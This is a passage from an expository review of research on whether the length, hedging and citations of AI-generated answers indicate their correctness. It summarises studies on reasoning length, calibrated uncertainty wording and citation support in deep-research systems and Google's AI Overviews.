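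Very short attempts can fail too. Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. Accuracy was highest for the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and question set, and it declined among the longest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. On these, accuracy peaked when an attempt was about as long as the model's usual correct attempt, or slightly shorter. Most attempts at easy questions succeeded and most attempts at the hardest questions failed, whatever their length.

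The remaining gap has two plausible explanations. Long reasoning might cause errors, because each extra step is another chance to make one. Or a model might reason for longer because it hasn't found a convincing solution. The chemistry results favor the second explanation, because a higher reasoning setting generally improved performance.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B got 26.5% of the chemistry questions right on its medium reasoning setting and 47.5% on high. More room to reason helped it overall, even though its longer answers were more often wrong. Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer its shorter answers whether or not they were right. Accuracy held up fairly well, and most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers getting shorter. If the extra text had been causing most of the errors, cutting it should have raised accuracy noticeably. Neither result is decisive, and extra text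 may still cause some of the errors.

The strength of the pattern varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a mid-length group and was 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. This model usually produces long reasoning, so a long attempt is normal for it.

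The relationship between length and quality also depends on the task. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its attempts with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The correlation was statistically significant for only two models, and weak in both. Still, a positive correlation makes sense, because the score penalizes a model for each causal link it misses.

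In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people's and models' attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' reasoning was longer when they failed. This may be because some people give up early on a puzzle they can't solve, while models keep writing. On a set of relational puzzles, however, each model made only five to eight errors, and whether models' reasoning was longer when they failed depended on how Wang fitted the data. It may therefore be sensible to treat long reasoning as a sign of care in people but not in models.

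### What the length of the output says about correctness

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues tested whether longer answers to radiology questions are more likely to be correct. They gave 169 multiple-choice questions to 34 models. The median length was 280 tokens for right answers and 256 for wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. A randomly chosen right answer was longer than a randomly chosen wrong one about 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

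The researchers then repeated the test with a report of relevant evidence attached to each question. Outputs became more than twice as long, and the average share of models answering correctly rose from 74% to 81%. The evidence is a more likely cause of this improvement than the added length. Right and wrong answers were now almost equally long, at 660 and 668 tokens, so length was practically useless for judging a single answer to a question with evidence attached. The study pooled models of very different ability, however, so it could have missed a link between length and correctness within individual models.

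Length has a clearer effect when the answer is a long text full of facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) instructed a model to write biographies of different lengths and measured what share of the facts were correct. The share was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. If there were one fact in every ten words, the short biography would have about 9.5 correct facts and 0.5 errors, and the long one about 45 correct facts and 5 errors. Each fact in the long biography is less likely to be correct, but the reader gets almost five times as many correct facts. Which one is better depends on whether the reader needs a full account or needs to avoid mistakes.

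### When extra length adds something

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to work out why judge models tend to prefer long answers. They divide an answer's perceived quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is how likely the judge is to accept the answer for reasons unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict given the question. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds almost no information mass, because the second copy is predictable.

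To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same 805 prompts in different ways and then judge each version against its ordinary answers. Answers pasted three times in a row lost more often than they won. Answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. But when they asked GPT-4 for detail without repetition or unrelated padding, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. GPT-4's judgments seemed to depend more on added information than on length itself.

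This helps explain the appeal of length, but it doesn't show that the longer answers were better. GPT-4 both wrote and judged them, and an invented detail can be as hard to predict as a true one. Adding the parts of the formula together is also an assumption, since the experiments show only that each part affects the judge's choice. If the sum is taken literally, enough extra information could make up for a wrong answer, which makes no sense for a question such as which planet is the largest.

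Length has value when a complete answer must cover several points. A one-word answer such as "Jupiter" can be complete. But if someone asks what to check before buying a used car, an answer that covers rust, service history and unpaid loans is better than one that mentions only the tires, and it has to be longer. Even so, counting the relevant points covered is a better test than counting words, since a long answer could spend 300 words on the tires.

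### Length and people's ability to catch errors

A longer answer might also help by giving readers more to check. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations mainly made people more confident. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether people could catch errors. The researchers showed 24 participants, mostly professionals, GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put in a wrong conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards divided them into short, medium and long.

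Participants recognized correct AI answers as correct an estimated 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length. They were worse at spotting wrong answers, catching an estimated 54% of medium-length ones, 31% of long ones and 25% of short ones, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

The large gap between right and wrong answers suggests that participants were inclined to agree with the AI. The advantage of medium length is much less certain. The seven wrong answers were split among three groups, so each group had only two or three on average, and one unusually obvious error could have produced the result. The uncertainty ranges for the three lengths also overlap, with 36% to 71% for medium answers and 13% to 42% for short ones. Friedman and colleagues could have tested length better by writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer. Their results give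 no reason to expect longer explanations to help people notice a mistake, but they are too limited to support a recommended word count.

### Using length in practice

Length is most useful as a warning when one model has attempted the same question several times. An attempt much longer than the others is suspect, particularly in mathematics and on questions the model only sometimes gets right. Evaluators should first set aside attempts that hit the token limit and report them separately. They should base the cutoff for "much longer" on checked answers by the same model on the same kind of task, because a length that is unusual for DeepSeek-R1 may be normal for Qwen3. Even with such a cutoff, they should check a long attempt rather than reject it, because *U-Space* (2026) found that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially.

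The length of answers to different questions mostly reflects what the user asked. It can help a user decide which answers to check first, but it shouldn't count for or against a model unless other models have answered the same questions.

The length of a single multiple-choice answer like those in the radiology study is almost no evidence of whether it is correct. Length is also weak evidence for a single reply in ordinary conversation, where the extra text may be padding, useful background or the model's usual style. The reader can check the answer to a short question and ignore the rest of the reply. When a question calls for a full account, the reader needs to know which important points are missing and which of the stated ones are false, and neither can be determined from a word count.

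## Judging an answer by its hedges

Unlike a word count, a hedge is explicitly about how far to trust a claim. If "probably" and "I think" appeared mainly in an assistant's wrong answers, readers would know which answers to check. This is hard to test because assistants have several ways of sounding cautious, and only some of them concern whether the answer is right.

### Hedges, confidence statements, caveats and refusals

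Suppose someone asks whether an adult can take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together. "Yes, I think so" contains an unprompted hedge. If they also ask how sure the assistant is, it might reply "Yes, 90% sure", which is a requested confidence statement. "Yes, but ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines" contains a safety caveat, and "I can't give medical advice" is a refusal.

Safety caveats mostly depend on the topic. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. When users gave no information about themselves, 91% of the answers contained a caveat. When users said they had just received a prescription, 99% did, even though some of the questions were unrelated to medication, such as those about ladders or grease fires. The researchers didn't check whether these answers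 were right, but a caveat that appears in nine out of ten answers can't do much to identify the wrong ones.

A refusal makes no claim, so it can't be right or wrong in the way an answer can. If an evaluator treats refusals as extremely hedged answers and also marks them as wrong, hedges will seem to predict errors better than they do. Requests for clarification cause the same problem, since "I'm not sure which team you mean" contains a hedge but no answer.

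A model asked to state its confidence may express it differently than it does in the answers ordinary users see. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the calibration of several confidence measures on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than confidence stated as a number, but worse calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options.

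### What a useful hedge has to do

A useful hedge appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If an assistant ends every answer with "I may be mistaken", the hedge is true, but it separates wrong answers from right ones no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5).

Good calibration alone doesn't make hedges useful. If a model gets 60% of questions right and marks every answer "60% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the marks don't help the user decide which answers to check.

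A hedge can also be a rare but reliable sign of error. If an assistant hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a hedge is a good reason to be suspicious. The absence of a hedge is only weak reassurance, because 70% of the wrong answers have none.

Some words that look like hedges are part of the claim. "Ibuprofen may upset the stomach" is true, but deleting "may" would make it a false statement about everyone who takes the drug.

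### How often wrong answers have hedges

The most direct evidence on unprompted hedges comes from the main experiment by Sadi and colleagues, published in November 2026. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. The experiment used five models with publicly downloadable weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one clear and one that left out who or what the question was about. A question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, but a model that answered the second form had to guess who or what the user meant. If models hedge when they guess, their answers to the second form should contain hedges.

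Two of the researchers classified the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and "definitely" counted as assertive. The middle level, "qualified", included plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally".

Of the wrong answers, 24.7% had hedges, compared with 11.1% of the right ones. The percentages in the paper imply roughly these counts:

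| Wording | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

So the hedges gave some indication of whether an answer was wrong. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between AI models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high in a wrong answer as in a right one, so hard questions alone are unlikely to explain the link.

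But this information has little practical use. A user who discarded every hedged answer would lose a sixth of the answers, including 72 correct ones, and the error rate would fall only from 44.3% to 40.2%. A user who checked the 200 hedged answers would find 128 mistakes, compared with about 89 from checking 200 answers at random, but would miss the other 390 mistakes. The AUROC of the three-level code was 0.56.

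The subject of a question predicted errors better than hedging in the answer did. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones. Flagging every specialist question, without looking at the answers, would give an AUROC of about 0.62. This comparison is slightly biased against hedging, because about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which was designed to trick models.

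The models worded their answers in much the same way when they were guessing what the user meant. When a question left out its subject, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. Of these answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear questions. Yet 27.3% of the wrong answers to unclear questions had hedges, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to unclear questions mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumption about whom or what the user meant.

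### A marking mistake, and other limits of the study

In the first set of marks, both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rules said to count them separately. The raters agreed closely on correctness, with a kappa of 0.85, so the usual check on raters didn't reveal the error. Sadi and colleagues noticed it when they compared the marks with the categories in their own rules. They then reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI assistant and reclassified 247 of them as neither right nor wrong.

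This matters a lot for hedges, because a request for clarification often begins with "I'm not sure". In the most extreme case, all 247 replies would have counted as wrong answers with hedges. The share of wrong answers with hedges would then have been 49% instead of 24.7%, and hedging would have looked like a decent sign that an answer was wrong.

The raters' agreement on the code for hedges was poor at first (a kappa of 0.50), so they reread the definitions and scored it again, after which they agreed perfectly. Some of the "unhedged" answers also contained weak hedges, because "likely" was placed in the middle level. A broader definition of hedging might have caught more errors, or it might only have flagged more correct answers.

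The set-up may have discouraged hedging. The researchers told the models to answer concisely, which could lead them to drop phrases like "I think", and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so nobody could have answered them reliably even in their clear form. The study included none of the leading commercial models, and the five it tested varied. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super about 18%. The 0.56 is therefore good evidence about how these models word answers to short factual questions by default, but only a rough guide to other assistants.

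### Why the same phrase means different things on different tests

It might seem possible to look up how reliable a model is when it writes "fairly certain". Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this quantity marker confidence and define it as

marker confidence = right answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase.

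If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the phrase has a marker confidence of 80%. Researchers told seven models, including GPT-4o, to express their confidence in words while answering seven sets of questions. They measured marker confidence on part of each set and used it to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 points when they came from a different one.

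Marker confidence varies between question sets partly because some sets are harder. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 20% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. On an easy test of 100 questions, where it gets 90 right, it will use the word in 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The marker confidence is then 82%, the share of answers containing "probably" that are right. On a hard test of 100 questions, where it gets 40 right, the same rates give 8 right answers and 24 wrong ones, for a marker confidence of 25%. In the study, too, marker confidence tended to be higher on the sets where the model was more accurate.

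The models used the phrases differently on different subjects, which difficulty can't fully explain. If a model used each phrase in the same way on every set, harder questions would lower every phrase's marker confidence but leave the phrases in the same order. But the average rank correlation between sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues counted only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times, so rare phrases don't explain the low correlation. The more accurate models used the phrases more consistently.

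### Do models follow a standard of their own?

A model might still use hedges consistently in a way that marker confidence misses. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure, which would mislead people, but a program could decode the model's confidence from it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

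The researchers replaced correctness with a measure of the model's own certainty. For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the same question several more times, and a judge model checked how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If one in ten did, the sentence got a confidence of 0.9. They then averaged these scores over all sentences containing "perhaps" to get the model's internal confidence for that word.

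Most of the consistency in how the models ordered the phrases came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When "no hedge" was included as one of the phrases, the order was reasonably stable from one set to another, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for one very small model.

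It therefore makes sense to note only whether a model hedges, and to ignore fine distinctions between "probably" and "I believe". Even a perfectly consistent model's hedges would reflect only its own certainty, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time someone asks.

### Getting models to hedge better

Default wording isn't the best that models can do. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked crowdworkers to rate from 0 to 100 how confident various sentences sounded, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They then used the program to score models' answers, first with ordinary prompts and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. These are the AUROC figures for SimpleQA, a test of short and difficult factual questions:

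| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

For some models, adding one sentence to the prompt made a large difference, so they had information about their likely errors that their ordinary wording left out. The figures somewhat overstate how informative hedges are, because the researchers counted a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. This may be why GPT-5-mini did so well on SimpleQA with the ordinary prompt, since its AUROC on an easier test was only 0.54. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges were more informative when it reasoned before answering, which is another reason to think that models can hedge better than they did in the November study.

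Training can make a model hedge without being told to. The same researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each of 200 questions ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning. They then trained the model on sentences worded to sound less sure where its answers had disagreed more. With an ordinary prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. On SimpleQA it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which was lower than the model had scored before this training when told to hedge.

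Another approach is to correct the wording afterwards. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and adjust that estimate using questions with known answers. They then look up phrases that convey the adjusted confidence and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, the rewritten answers should sound about 60% sure. The method improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those used for the adjustment.

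Better calibration doesn't necessarily make wrong answers easier to pick out. The adjustment moves the confidence scores up or down but normally keeps them in the same order, so if the original wording couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the corrected wording can't either. The method can also start from a better signal, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, and put that into words. Either way, the results on marker confidence suggest that a new subject would need a new adjustment.

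### A system whose hedges tracked accuracy

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, October 2026) presents a system for questions where the facts a model looks up may contradict what it already knows. Before answering, the model writes short notes of what it knows about the question, once normally and five more times with some randomness. Notes that keep reappearing are more likely to be true. A small network, trained on notes the researchers could check, estimates the chance that each note is right and adjusts that estimate for how useful the note would be.

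The result determines the hedge attached to the note. At 0.8 or above it is "I am confident", from 0.5 to 0.8 it is "I believe", and below that it is "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then writes an answer that separates what the looked-up facts say from what it knows itself. With Qwen3.5-35B as the model, the claims from its own knowledge were right this often:

| Wording | Claims | Right |
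|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 120 | 41.7% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% |

Accuracy fell as the stated certainty fell, and the same happened with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (70.9%, 51.2% and 30.0%). The pattern is much clearer than in the November study. But Qwen expressed doubt in only 219 of 2,603 claims, so discarding those claims would lower its error rate only from about 38% to 36%. Llama expressed doubt more often, and discarding its doubtful claims would lower its error rate from about 40% to 33%.

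With Qwen, the most useful wording was "I am confident", because it marked a large group of claims that were right far more often than the unmarked ones. Ranking the claims by all four levels gives an AUROC of about 0.62.

These figures come from data that Pham and Tran used while developing the system, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. Pham and Tran also had to train the network separately for each model. When they applied the Qwen network to Llama's notes, its calibration error rose from 2 or 3 percentage points to about 10. The system shows that hedges can track accuracy when someone builds and checks the connection, but it gives no reason to trust the hedges of an assistant for which nobody has done this.

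### How readers react to hedges

An informative hedge helps only if readers notice it and interpret it correctly. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations only raised people's confidence, but cautious wording had the intended effect. For all three models in the study, people trusted answers that began "I am not sure" least, those that began "I am somewhat sure" more, and those that began "I am sure" most.

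The probabilities that the models gave to their answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. To see whether better hedges would close the gap, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording a participant had seen happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

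Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the hedges matched the model's confidence. Most people didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A good hedge should help most in ordinary use, where people can look the answer up.

Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova and colleagues had seven to ten native speakers of each language give a range for how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was right. The average range for English sentences was 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain sentences than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. These differences are tentative because there were so few raters per language, but a hedge that conveys the right level of confidence in English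 may not do so in translation.

Confident wording can hide mistakes even from people asked to find them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, and crowdworkers marked the errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text sounded assertive.

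Crowdworkers made the opposite mistake with the cautious texts, reporting more factual errors in them than in texts written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Across all the texts, the correlation between how assertive a text seemed and its overall quality rating was 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove that raters were rewarding tone, because good texts may also sound more assured. But together with the missed errors, it gives developers reason to worry that training on such ratings will teach models to stop hedging.

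### Do judge models reward hedges or punish them?

The evidence conflicts on whether judge models mark answers down for hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judge models, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while people did not. The 2026 study of language models that review scientific papers also found that hedging lowered scores. But when GPT-4V rated answers about pictures, the preferred answers had more hedges than the rejected ones.

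The 2024 test was about wording, whereas the answers about pictures also differed in content. If one answer says a blurred animal "appears to be a dog" and the other firmly calls it a wolf, a judge can prefer the first for its accuracy. Differences in accuracy can't explain why judges also rewarded wordier, more hedged answers with the same content, but the extra words may have mattered more than the hedges in those cases.

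The effect of a hedge probably also depends on the task. In a short factual answer, a hedge usually applies to the whole answer. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" names the same city as "Canberra" but gives the judge a reason to doubt it. A description of a picture contains many details, so a hedge on one of them leaves the rest intact. The hedge also offers some protection if the judge is checking for invented details, because "possibly a wolf" is harder to call false than "a wolf".

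The difference between tasks may also explain why people ignored hedges in the 2024 test but seemed to be swayed by tone in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. People can more easily disregard the wording of a short answer than that of a whole product description, where finding an error takes work and a confident tone tempts them to stop looking.

The judges were also different models with different instructions, so the conflict may have several causes. A better test would give one judge both kinds of task and add the same hedges to claims known to be right or wrong. If the judge is responding to honesty about uncertainty, a hedge should raise the score of a wrong claim more than that of a right one. An equal change in both scores, up or down, would mean that the judge is grading style.

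## Judging an answer by its citations

A hedge can warn readers to be careful, but citations are the only stylistic feature that can lead them straight to evidence. However, an assistant can add a link to any claim. The link is useful only if the page supports the claim, and few readers open the page to check.

### Five checks

Suppose someone asks how long homemade garlic oil keeps, and an assistant replies "About a month in the fridge" and includes a link. Checking the answer takes five steps, roughly in order of difficulty.

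1. Does the link open? The assistant may have invented the address, or the page may have moved.
2. Is the page on the subject? It might be a guide to buying olive oil.
3. Does the page support the claim? It might be about garlic oil but recommend using it within days.
4. Is the claim true? The page could be a blog that really does recommend a month. The citation would then be faithful and the advice dangerous, because the bacteria that cause botulism can grow in garlic oil.
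5. Is anything important missing or uncited? If the answer never mentions botulism, it is incomplete however good its links are. It may also make other claims with no link at all.

A program can quickly test whether a link works, but judging whether the page is relevant and supports the claim requires reading it. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from other sources, and judging whether the answer is complete requires knowing what a good answer would contain. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, for example when a model states a fact from its training data and attaches a poor link.

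### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators measure citation support with citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support the claims beside them. Recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation.

Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and gives one link each for eight of them. If six of the links support their claims, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. An assistant could reach 100% precision by giving a link only for the claim it was surest of, but its recall would be 10%. Reporting precision alone therefore rewards an assistant for leaving difficult claims uncited.

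Low recall can come from lost citations as well as invented claims. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research" systems, in which several language-model agents search the web, take notes and write a long report. They distinguished invented claims from claims that appeared in an agent's material but had lost some or all of their citations. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. These shares are approximate because the judge model that sorted the errors matched the human annotators' category for 76% of 50 test sentences.

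### Fourteen models and three checks

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put 14 models through the first three checks. Each model searched the web and wrote reports on research questions. A program then paired every cited claim with its link and tried to open the page, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

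| Model | Link opened | Page on subject | Page supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking whether links work and whether pages are relevant hardly separates the best model from the others. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on working links and was only two points behind on relevance, but it was 29 points behind on whether the cited page supported the claim. A reader who opened GPT-5.4's links and glanced at the headlines would almost always have been reassured, although the page supported the claim less than half the time. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages describe May 2026, but checking only the headline is probably still risky.

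For the last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, the judge compared each claim with a page rather than with the facts. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its claims were false.

The companies whose models made the most cited claims had lower support, meaning that the cited sources backed those claims less often. GPT-5 Mini made the most cited claims, 1,272, and had the lowest support of the commercial models. With so few companies, many other differences between their models could explain this.

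### More searching, less support

A better test holds the model fixed. The same researchers varied how many tool calls (such as web searches) two models could make before writing a report. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
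| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates of working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models kept finding pages on the right subject.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models were overloaded and attributed facts to the wrong pages. The results of Hirsch and colleagues make this plausible. When AI-Q's search agent copied passages from a single page, 3.8% of the passages had mistakes, compared with 62.0% of the sampled sentences when it summarized all the pages returned by a search.

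The design of the audit may also have contributed. A report based on 150 searches probably makes more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and may put several links after one sentence. The audit scored each link separately, so two links that each supported half of a sentence could both fail. The figures for reports based on two searches are also likely to be imprecise, because those reports can't cite many pages.

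The decline is large enough that models probably cite less reliably when they have more to read. But the experiment doesn't show that searching less gives better answers, because it didn't measure whether the reports based on more searching were more accurate or complete. A report can improve in both respects while its citations get worse.

### What the automated checker could get wrong

The judge model checked relevance using only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper mentions this limit for relevance but not for support. If it also applied to support, a claim whose evidence came later on the page would have looked unsupported.

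The audit also scored a claim zero whether the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge unsure. These failures differ a lot in seriousness. If a page about garlic oil recommends using it within days, the assistant's figure of a month is probably wrong. If the page doesn't discuss storage, the reader has learned nothing about the claim.

When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. In a paragraph of four sentences with one link at the end, a page that supported only the last sentence would count as one success and three failures. That is fair only if readers take the link to cover the whole paragraph. The rule could also affect how the models rank, since some put a link after every sentence and others after every paragraph.

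The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to adjust it, too few to correct each of the 14 models' scores separately. The judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gaps, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, but they may well explain differences of a few points.

### Google's answers to health questions

None of this shows whether answers with well-supported claims are better. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Citation Matter?* using Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a test in which doctors have listed what each answer should include or avoid. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and the overviews that cited sources cited 8.5 on average.

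The researchers used HallOumi, a small language model trained to compare statements with documents, to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. They found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements that HallOumi could check. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages.

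Two people also coded 100 of the statements. HallOumi recognized 51 of the 67 that they considered supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9%). These error rates make it possible to correct the total. If *t* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

0.761*t* + 0.091(1 − *t*).

The first term is the share of statements it correctly marks as supported, and the second is the share it wrongly marks as supported. Setting the sum equal to 0.471 gives *t* = 0.567, so the cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements. The uncertainty range is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 hand-coded statements.

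This figure excludes another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. When they are included, only about 40% of factual statements had a citation that supported them, which is a rough estimate of citation recall. Both figures exclude 2,618 statements for which at least one cited page was unreadable and none of the others supported the statement.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the doctors' lists, after removing the links and citation marks so that they couldn't influence the grade. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of the statements were false. But for 2,065 questions the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

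### No link between support and quality

Overviews with better-supported statements didn't score higher for accuracy and completeness combined. The rank correlation between an overview's support rate and its combined score was 0.01. The 320 overviews with no sources averaged 40.4%, and those with sources averaged 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues give three possible explanations. The pages may be out of date or may disagree with accepted medical advice, in which case repeating them faithfully doesn't help. Google's model may rely mostly on what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. Their data can't show which is right, but comparing the model's answers with and without search would help.

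The measurements may also have hidden a real relation. HallOumi makes mistakes and could check only about four statements per overview, so each overview's support rate was noisy. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero. The overviews also lost most of their points for omissions, which the support rate can't measure.

Each question also had only one overview, so, as with pooled AUROC figures, readers can't use the correlation to choose between two answers to the same question. The comparison with uncited overviews has the same problem. Google left out sources more often on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%), and the high-risk questions had higher scores, largely because they included emergencies, where the overviews usually advised getting help. If the same questions had been answered both with and without sources, the cited answers might have scored higher.

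The questions were much longer than ordinary searches, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,714 questions of 44 words or fewer. This time, better-supported overviews scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.06. Even if that correlation is real, it is far too weak to help anyone pick out good answers.

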